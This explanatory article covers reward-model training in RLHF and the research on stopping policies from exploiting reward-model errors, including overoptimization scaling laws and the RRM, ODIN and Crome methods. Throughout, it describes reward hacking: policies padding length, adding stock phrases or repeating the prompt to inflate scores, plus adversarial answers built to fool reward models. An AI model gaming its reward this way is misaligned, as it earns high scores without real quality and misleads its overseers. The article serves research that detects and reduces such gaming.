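# Training reward models to ignore artifacts: causal data augmentation, ensembles and uncertainty penalties

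## How reward models are trained and how policies exploit their errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward responses that people prefer, on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good response. Developers first collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that scores a response to a prompt or picks the better of two. They then optimize the language model, called the "policy" in this role, to score well on the reward model. The reward model replaces human judges at this stage because asking a person about every response would cost far too much.

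A reward model is only an estimate fitted to a limited number of comparisons, so some responses score highly because of its errors. Optimization moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, including these.

### Preference pairs and the models fitted to them

The training data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The choice may come from a paid rater, votes on a website, or another model.

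The most common kind of reward model gives each response a number, r(x, y), and treats the rater's choice as a noisy comparison of two such numbers. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training minimizes the average of the following loss over all pairs:

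loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and a single score means little on its own. The loss also doesn't depend on why the chosen response scores higher, so the model can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses.

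A pairwise ranker instead takes in the prompt and both responses at once and estimates which response is better. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained one at Google DeepMind for *RRM*. Its input lists the prompt, response A and response B, and it outputs the letter "A" or "B". The probability of "A" is the estimated probability that response A is better. The team swapped the order of the responses at random so that position would not predict the label. A pairwise ranker can represent everything that a Bradley-Terry model can and more, because its estimate need not come from subtracting two separate scores.

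### Two ways to optimize against a reward model

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes many small updates, each of which raises the probability of responses that scored well. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

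average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

To compute the KL divergence, take responses sampled from the current policy, divide each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, so researchers use it to measure optimization pressure. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

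For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, 8.4 for n = 12,500 and 10 for n = 60,000. Pressure grows only with the logarithm of n, so each additional nat takes nearly three times as many samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers state it as an equality. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so its true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers.

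### How a reward model learns an artifact

An artifact is a feature of a response that predicts the preference label in the data but does not make the response better for its prompt. Length is the best-studied example. Others include bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:".

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical dataset in which the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs. A model that only counts tokens can then pick the preferred response 80% of the time. It minimizes its Bradley-Terry loss by scoring the longer response log 4 (about 1.39) higher than the shorter one, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 (a coin flip) to 0.50 without using the prompt. Ordinary preference data do little to correct this, because both responses in a pair nearly always address the prompt, so almost no example penalizes a model for ignoring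 it. Liu and colleagues also show that when artifact and quality are perfectly correlated, it is impossible to determine from the data which one the model should rely on, because it can shift weight from one to the other without changing any of its predictions.

Real datasets have a milder skew. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human judgments of answers to open questions), 59.6% in StackExchange (upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). The reward models they trained on these datasets relied on length much more than these percentages would suggest. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Their explanation is that most pairs are hard to learn from, so a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response is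 preferred, has an outsized influence.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found the same amplification for other features. In a sample of training data for widely used reward models, when only one of two responses had list formatting, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. The team also rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with human judges' choices. The human figure rests on only 100 pairs per feature, so its exact size is uncertain.

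Artifacts remain a problem in recent reward models, though not always the same ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test. All five scored wrong answers higher when they lacked a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". An older model favored long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, favored short ones and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

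### Why optimization seeks out the errors

Even a reward model that is wrong on only a few percent of responses can do harm, because the policy's responses change during training. Optimization favors responses that score high, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving.

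The simplest version of this needs no artifact at all. Suppose that the score equals true quality plus independent random error, both with a normal distribution. Among responses with a given score, the expected share of the score's excess over the average that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, quality still rises with the score, but on average only half as much, so a response that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be only 1 point better than the mean response.

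Quality can fall once the policy produces responses unlike those in the training data. Longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that raters saw, and the reward model then extends the pattern to lengths where it no longer holds. Or length may never have helped. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality in the data, but padding an answer adds no information. In either case, the reward model's accuracy on its original test data is weak evidence of its accuracy on the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the policy produces after optimization.

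Singhal and colleagues found that PPO on the WebGPT data raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained; the rest came from the shift to longer answers. Of the three datasets they studied, WebGPT had the weakest length skew but the largest share of reward gain due to length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favor longer answers. Reward models can also learn artifacts unrelated to length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give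 high scores to responses containing apologies.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Locating it requires measuring true quality at many levels of optimization, which would take a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced those judgments with a synthetic setup that most later studies have copied. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and measured the resulting quality with the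 gold model.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Roughly, α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain (this β is not the penalty coefficient above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β would double both the peak's height and its distance from the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gently.

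The team chose both forms by trial and error, but the best-of-n curve, which they settled on using data up to n = 1,000, went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization.

Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across model sizes while β fell as size increased. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, while four passes over the same data were no better than one. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for data size.

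They were also surprised that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is not a fair basis for comparing the two methods.

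### What has changed since 2022

The rise and fall seen in these GPT-3 experiments has held up in later work. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models, and also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the study to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), those methods also overoptimize, sometimes before a single pass through the data.

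The missing law for data now has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. It follows that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, and that data buy improvement slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the fit was close. For their smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They also reweighted or selected samples from a fixed policy and did not train one.

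The finding on policy size looks less certain. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it rested on two sizes. Later results disagree with it and with each other. When Rafailov and colleagues tested direct methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing against judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The largest policy peaked around step 130, the next largest around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run.

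In the same study, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed test data at every size than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies they trained had a lower peak gold rating, which is a reason to distrust accuracy tests. The gold-model method is also limited, because a gold reward model is itself learned and may have artifacts of its own. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak gold rating began with the same line. A second learned judge, asked to compare the two kinds of policy, preferred those trained with verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases, a check that Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive.

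Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent these failures. Liu and colleagues propose repairing the data by mixing prompts and responses from different examples until artifacts stop predicting the label. Coste and colleagues propose penalizing uncertainty by lowering the reward wherever several reward models disagree. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that policies can be expected to exploit any one-off repair, because reward models rely on several correlated artifacts and blocking one redirects optimization toward the rest.

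## Mixing prompts and answers so that artifacts stop predicting the label

Liu and colleagues train the reward model to take the prompt into account by also pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts. An answer paired with a different prompt keeps artifacts such as stock phrases but is usually no longer relevant. They call a reward model trained on the enlarged dataset a robust reward model, or RRM. The method requires no new ratings and no advance list of artifacts.

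### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. The graph behind RRM contains the prompt X, the two responses Y₁ and Y₂, and three further variables:

- S, the contextual signal, is how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other. It depends on X, Y₁ and Y₂.
- A, the artifact, collects whatever in the two responses might influence the label regardless of the prompt. It depends only on Y₁ and Y₂.
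- C, the label, is 1 if the rater prefers Y₁ and 0 if the rater prefers Y₂.

An arrow runs from S to C, and another may run from A to C. Liu and colleagues want a reward model that predicts labels as if there were no arrow from A to C.

Ordinary data cannot settle the question when artifact and quality are perfectly correlated. If the log-odds of Y₁ winning are βS and A = kS, then

βS = (β − k)S + A

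The left side describes a rater who ignores the artifact and the right side describes one swayed by it, but both produce the same labels. Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but weaker correlations can also mislead a reward model, because no dataset records S and the model has to infer both S and A from the same text. The training data also doesn't include comparisons of the same two answers under a different prompt.

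If no arrow runs from A to C, the graph implies two independence conditions:

1. Given the two responses, A and C are independent.
2. Given S, A and C are independent. Among pairs with the same difference in real quality, the artifact does not predict the winner.

One way to meet the first condition is to hold two answers fixed and change the prompt. One way to meet the second is to keep an on-topic answer as the winner and vary the off-topic answer it beats, so the artifacts vary while the outcome stays the same.

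### The algorithm

The algorithm shuffles the dataset twice and lines up the copies, so that each triplet (a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers) gets two random partners. Three triplets contain three prompts and six answers, which allow 45 combinations of one prompt with two answers. Liu and colleagues use the 15 that contain the first triplet's prompt and label them by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt (1 pair), the rater's choice stands.
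- If only one answer belongs to the prompt (8 pairs), that answer wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt (6 pairs), the label is a tie, with a target probability of 0.5.

The second rule applies even when the rater rejected the on-topic answer. The team assumes that a rejected answer is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

The original dataset had 700,000 pairs from eight public sources. Adding fourteen new pairs for each would create 9.8 million, most of them probably too easy to teach the model anything. The team therefore trained an ordinary reward model, a pairwise ranker built on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. This meant keeping pairs with one on-topic answer if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 or less,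 and tie pairs if it gave either answer 0.7 or more. They kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million scored pairs, which brought the total to 2.4 million with the originals. The team trained RRM on this combined set with the same recipe as the ordinary model.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of chosen answers and no rejected answers begin with "Sure, here is the response:", and that the phrase is unrelated to the topic. The table gives the expected number of pairs per prompt in which only the winner, or only the loser, contains the phrase. "Borrowed" answers come from the two partner triplets.

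| Winner | Loser | Pairs | Phrase only in winner | Phrase only in loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Rejected | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chosen | Borrowed chosen | 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chosen | Borrowed rejected | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rejected | Borrowed chosen | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | Borrowed rejected | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the original data, whenever only one answer has the phrase, that answer wins. With the eight cross-prompt pairs added, it wins about 56% of the time (0.48/0.86). If each of the six tie pairs counts as half a win, the figure falls to about 53%.

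The cross-prompt pairs are exactly balanced, with 0.38 on each side, because on-topic and borrowed answers come from the same pool. Any feature that an answer keeps when it is paired with a different prompt is therefore as common among the winners as among the losers. This includes artifacts that nobody has noticed, which is the method's main attraction. All of the remaining skew comes from the one original pair.

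These figures describe the data before filtering, and the filter matters a good deal. If the team had cut the new pairs to 1.7 million at random, the original pairs would have made up a larger share of the data, and answers with the phrase would still have won about 72% of the time. But a model that has learned to favor the phrase makes more mistakes when the losing answer contains it, so a filter that keeps the pairs the model gets wrong keeps more counterexamples than a random cut would.

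The lengths in the real dataset suggest that this happened. In the original data, the chosen answer was the longer of the two in about 60% of pairs. In the final dataset, chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones. Adding balanced pairs can dilute a skew but not reverse it, so the filter probably caused the reversal. The reversal may be harmful, since Fein and colleagues found a bias toward short answers in several newer reward models.

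### Results

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. RRM raised average accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%, but unevenly:

| Category | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |

Most of the gain comes from Chat Hard. Many pairs in that category compare a correct answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question, and the cross-prompt pairs train the model to make a similar distinction. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompt-independent artifacts matter less in Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. That would explain why the Reasoning score didn't rise, but not why it fell by four points. The drop may be partly due to dilution, because original pairs made up only 29% of the training data after augmentation, and only those pairs require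 the model to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one to the same problem.

The team then tested the policies that each reward model produced. For best-of-n, the reward model chose among answers from Gemma-2-9b-it. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs, the reward model supplied the pairs by picking the best and worst of five sampled answers to each prompt. AlpacaEval-2 uses a judge model to compare the resulting answers with GPT-4's. Because the judge favors long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of the result without the effect of length.

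| Method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
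| DPO | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without tie pairs | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

RRM did better on both measures with much shorter answers. Going from 8 to 64 samples raised the length-controlled win rate by about 15 points with RRM and by less than 4 with the ordinary model. But even best-of-64 applies only mild optimization pressure, at most about 3.2 nats of KL divergence.

Tie pairs made little difference. Without them, both AlpacaEval-2 win rates fell by less than one point. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, dropping them lowered the first-turn score from 8.70 to 8.65 but raised the second-turn score from 7.87 to 8.21, and the overall score rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

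Repeating the experiment with smaller reward models, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2b-it, gave a smaller gain on RewardBench (71.01% to 72.25%) and again a loss in Reasoning. Best-of-n selection still improved greatly, with the length-controlled win rate at n = 64 rising from 47.32% to 60.42%. Of the ordinary models, the smaller one did better than the larger one on this measure (47.32% against 40.52%), although it was almost 10 points less accurate on RewardBench. The answers it chose were about a quarter shorter, so the larger model's higher accuracy evidently didn't keep it from favoring longer answers.

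Other teams have reproduced the benefit. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, found that RRM beat ordinary training on RewardBench in all six configurations they tried, though their own method, Crome, did better still. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, optimized policies against RRM with reinforcement learning, which Liu and colleagues had not done. They called RRM "quite a strong baseline", but training was much more stable with their own method, which adds answers from a policy trained to fool the reward model.

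### How much of the gain comes from length

The ODIN row in the table comes from a method that targets only one artifact. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and trained them with three losses:

- ranking loss: the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum r_Q + r_L
- length loss: |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)
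- orthogonality loss: |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weight vectors that produce the two scores

The length loss pushes r_Q's correlation with length toward zero and r_L's toward one. The orthogonality loss keeps the two weight vectors at right angles. Setting all of r_Q's weights to zero would satisfy both losses, so the team normalizes the weights to prevent this. After training, they discard r_L and optimize the policy against r_Q alone.

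On their test data, where the longer answer won 66% of the time, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When eight students compared policies with similar average answer lengths, they preferred those trained with ODIN. But the score was less independent of length than the near-zero correlation suggests. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. Combined with the 82.4% accuracy on the other pairs, this implies that ODIN favored the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. One possible reason is that the length loss measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts, whereas a policy gains reward by producing a better-scoring answer to the same prompt.

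Liu and colleagues regard ODIN as a special case of their framework in which length is the only artifact. When they retrained it on their own data, ODIN achieved 78% of RRM's improvement in length-controlled win rate under DPO. On MT-Bench, ODIN scored 8.39, slightly higher than RRM's 8.31, while the ordinary model scored 7.27. Correcting for length alone therefore accounts for most of the measured benefit.

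The remaining four-point gap and the raw win rates are evidence that RRM removes more than length bias. On raw win rate, ODIN's policy fell below the ordinary one, while RRM's rose above it despite its shorter answers. RRM's answers were about 10% longer than ODIN's, which may have helped with the judge. Other work also gives reason to want a method that covers many artifacts. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 patterns of reward hacking and concluded that the vulnerability is spread over several directions in a model's internal representations rather than limited to isolated surface cues.

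### What the independence conditions establish

The first condition supports the argument less than it seems to, because A by definition depends only on the two responses. If A is the difference in their lengths, for example, then fixing the responses fixes A, and a constant is independent of everything. The condition therefore holds whether or not length sways the rater, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. In one of their proofs, Liu and colleagues add random noise to A, which would give the condition some content, but the length of a given text and the presence of a phrase in it are fixed.

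Changing the prompt still has a practical use, because the same two answers now appear once with a winner, under their own prompt, and again as a tie under a different prompt. No rule based only on the answers can fit every label. This effect comes mostly from the tie pairs, and dropping them barely changed the results, so this half of the causal argument seems to contribute little in practice.

The second condition is substantive because it requires that the artifact not predict the winner once real quality is held constant. The augmented pairs approximately satisfy it, but only when one answer is on topic and the other is not. When both answers are on topic, the labels still come from raters, whom artifacts may have influenced.

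This limits what the paper's main proposition can mean. The proposition is that if a reward model trains on the original and augmented triplets together, the graph contains no causal edge from A to C. The proof is that such an edge would contradict how the new triplets were built. This applies to the labels on the new triplets, which a rule assigned without regard to artifacts. The original pairs keep the labels raters gave them, and the 56% in the worked example is what remains of those labels' influence. The proof also doesn't cover the trained network. Whether the network ignores artifacts depends on which function it learns, and functions that use artifacts can also fit the data.

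### Artifacts between two on-topic answers

Here is one such function. Let rel(x, y) be 1 if answer y belongs to prompt x and 0 otherwise, and let a(y) be 1 if the answer contains the stock phrase. Define the reward as

r(x, y) = rel(x, y) · (M + b · a(y)), with M large and b positive

Every off-topic answer scores 0, so the tie pairs fit exactly. Every on-topic answer beats every off-topic one by at least M, so the other cross-prompt pairs fit too. But between two on-topic answers, the one with the phrase scores higher by b, so the model still uses the artifact when both answers are relevant.

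In the worked example, this function has a lower training loss than the same function with b = 0, because the answer with the phrase always wins in the original pairs. The tie pairs exclude a simpler function, M · rel(x, y) + b · a(y), which would prefer an off-topic answer with the phrase to one without it, but they don't exclude the version above. Failing to exclude it matters because a policy under optimization nearly always produces on-topic answers, so what it learns depends on comparisons between those answers.

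Ordinary reward models may already perform the first half of such a strategy, recognizing off-topic answers, before any augmentation. Bukharin and colleagues tried to fool one with answers from other prompts, and no attempt over 128 prompts succeeded. If so, cross-prompt pairs might teach these models little. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, though, about a third of the scored pairs passed the filter, so their first model still had something to learn about how confident to be on at least some pairs.

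In an earlier experiment in 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried a simpler form of mixing, in which the rejected answer to one prompt is preferred to the chosen answer to another. Adding one such pair for each original pair would cancel the length skew exactly, because the kinds of answer that win in the original pairs lose in the added ones. The correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on StackExchange and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy on any of the three. The training therefore carried over to comparisons between on-topic answers, but much of the preference for length remained.

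The effect on policies was less consistent. After PPO, average length on WebGPT was 139 tokens, compared with 230 with the ordinary reward model. Length barely changed on StackExchange and rose from 94 to 112 tokens on RLCD. Simulated raters preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy in 49% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on StackExchange and 44% on RLCD.

The best evidence against the relevance-first objection is a test in which Liu and colleagues planted an artifact. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of chosen answers, as in the worked example, and trained an ordinary model and an RRM on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval-2 prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, put the phrase in front of each answer with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and recorded how often each reward model's top choice contained it. All the answers were written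 for their prompts, so a model that checked relevance first and then used the artifact should have favored the phrase about as strongly as the ordinary model did, but RRM's top choice contained it less often. The team found the same result in a second test, in which they planted bold type and an emoji in the training data and then added the emoji to sampled answers.

So the network did not learn exactly the function above, even though doing so would have lowered the training loss. Perhaps discounting the phrase everywhere is easier to learn than discounting it only when an answer is off topic. However, the claim is only that RRM was more robust than the ordinary model. A model with no preference would choose the phrase exactly as often as the experimenters had inserted it. The experimenters also inserted the phrase at random, whereas a policy in training would search for whatever features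 still earn reward.

A fixed phrase is also the kind of artifact that mixing handles best, because it is identical under every prompt. The balance in the worked example does not extend to features that depend on the prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found that a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, could give high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Cross-prompt pairs do not protect against this, because repetition makes an answer look on topic, and the on-topic answer wins by rule in eight of the 15 pairs.

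The opposite problem arises with qualities that don't depend on the prompt. An unsafe answer is usually unsafe under any prompt, yet the rules can label a safe and an unsafe answer as a tie, or make an unsafe rejected answer the winner because it is on topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing such pairs with a separate safety model or AI feedback. Their own experiments showed no sign of harm on RewardBench, where Safety accuracy rose with the 9-billion-parameter model and stayed level with the smaller one. Similarly, clear prose and correct grammar improve an answer to almost any prompt, yet the graph counts them as artifacts. A model that checked relevance first could still favor them when comparing on-topic answers, but it could favor stock phrases in the same way, because mixing prompts and answers gives it no information about which of these features make an answer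 better.

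## Rewriting answers along the attributes that make them good

Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome to teach a reward model what makes one relevant answer better than another. A large language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute that makes it good, while everything else is meant to stay the same. The reward model then trains on the original and rewritten answers as a pair. The researchers assume that artifacts are often unknown and too numerous to list, but that only a few attributes determine quality for a given prompt and a language model can identify them.

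In the causal graph, an answer's true quality depends only on the prompt and the answer's causal attributes, such as accuracy. Artifacts may correlate with these attributes or with the prompt, but those correlations could change with a different rater or a different source of answers. The effect of the causal attributes on quality would stay the same.

### The procedure, worked through on one prompt

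The team started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the "oracle", the model that names the attributes and writes the new answers. One prompt in the data asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers give a table listing greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The chosen answer explains more fully how each one warms the planet, and the rejected answer ends by referring the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

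1. **List the attributes.** The oracle names five attributes that matter for this prompt and weights them: accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). For each attribute it then lists five elements that raise or lower it. The reference to a missing table, for example, lowers clarity. The weights play no part in the training loss.
2. **Rewrite the answers.** The oracle degrades the chosen answer on each attribute in turn and upgrades the rejected one, which makes ten rewrites. In the version with degraded accuracy, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". Degrading completeness empties the table's description column, and degrading format turns the table into running text. The chosen answer counts as better than each of its degraded versions, and each upgraded version counts as better than the rejected answer.
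3. **Verify them.** A further prompt asks a language model whether the intended attribute changed significantly and nothing else did. Nine of the ten rewrites passed. The upgrade in conciseness, which had also lost the table's header row, failed.
4. **Make tie pairs.** As in RRM, the team places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The chosen answer and its wordier version could, for instance, appear under a question about two standards for serial ports.
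5. **Filter.** The team applies the same filter as RRM to the new pairs. This shrinks the dataset from about 21 times its original size to 3.5 times.
6. **Train.** The reward model minimizes a combined loss:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over the original and rewritten pairs, and the second over the tie pairs, where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The team set λ to 1. A tie pair adds a minimum of log 2 (about 0.69) to the loss when its scores are equal, and adds 1.13 when they differ by 2. The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the tie term, evidently by mistake, since that sign would reward unequal scores.

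The example shows why the method draws up a new list of attributes for each prompt. Formatting is often an artifact, but here the user asked for a table. The rewrites also change more than one thing. All five upgrades dropped the stray reference to Table 1, whichever attribute the oracle was supposed to improve. The less concise version of the chosen answer also became less accurate, because it contradicts itself about whether cleared land reflects more or less sunlight, but it still passed verification.

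### Accuracy on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on three base models, each as a pairwise ranker and as a Bradley-Terry model. The last three columns give RRM's score first and Crome's second.

| Base model and type | Ordinary, average | RRM, average | Crome, average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
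| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 | 71.05 / 72.30 | 74.70 / 87.14 | 87.27 / 94.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 | 69.15 / 65.83 | 73.13 / 84.05 | 94.35 / 95.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 | 64.80 / 61.73 | 75.27 / 82.23 | 90.86 / 92.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 | 59.65 / 58.66 | 72.43 / 78.92 | 82.66 / 88.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 | 43.75 / 50.00 | 47.64 / 55.14 | 79.38 / 85.42 |
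| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 | 49.34 / 53.62 | 50.07 / 60.00 | 73.42 / 83.45 |

Crome has the best average in every row, mainly because of its Safety and Reasoning scores. RRM beats Crome on Chat Hard in three of the six rows and on the easier Chat category in five.

The size of the gain depends on the original data. When training started from 20,000 prompts in Skywork's preference dataset, which produces a stronger ordinary model, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to about 1.8. On the harder RewardBench 2, the 9-billion-parameter pairwise Crome model scored 63.56 overall, against 61.97 for RRM and 57.97 for the ordinary model. Crome led RRM by more than nine points on both factuality and safety, but trailed it on precise instruction following, math and focus. In math, Crome also scored below the ordinary model.

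Crome was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (74.0% against 74.6%). This small loss doesn't count against the method, because a model that stops relying on an artifact should lose some accuracy on data where the artifact still predicts the label. On 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, Crome scored 83.2%, RRM 67.7% and the ordinary model 63.5%. Refusals of harmful requests are usually short, so part of that gap may be the same gain seen in the Safety category.

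### Accuracy on transformed inputs

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues created reWordBench in 2025 to test whether a reward model keeps its ranking when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench examples, in three groups:

- controlled edits, such as adding quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or a random Twitter handle
- natural noise, such as typos, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back
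- edits for particular subjects, such as shortening code, swapping the usual answer formats in math problems, or putting a known jailbreak prompt in front of a harmful request

Wu's team had not released the data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its description and reported results on 23 transformations. With the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model, Crome beat RRM on 21 of them and raised average accuracy from about 64% to 73%.

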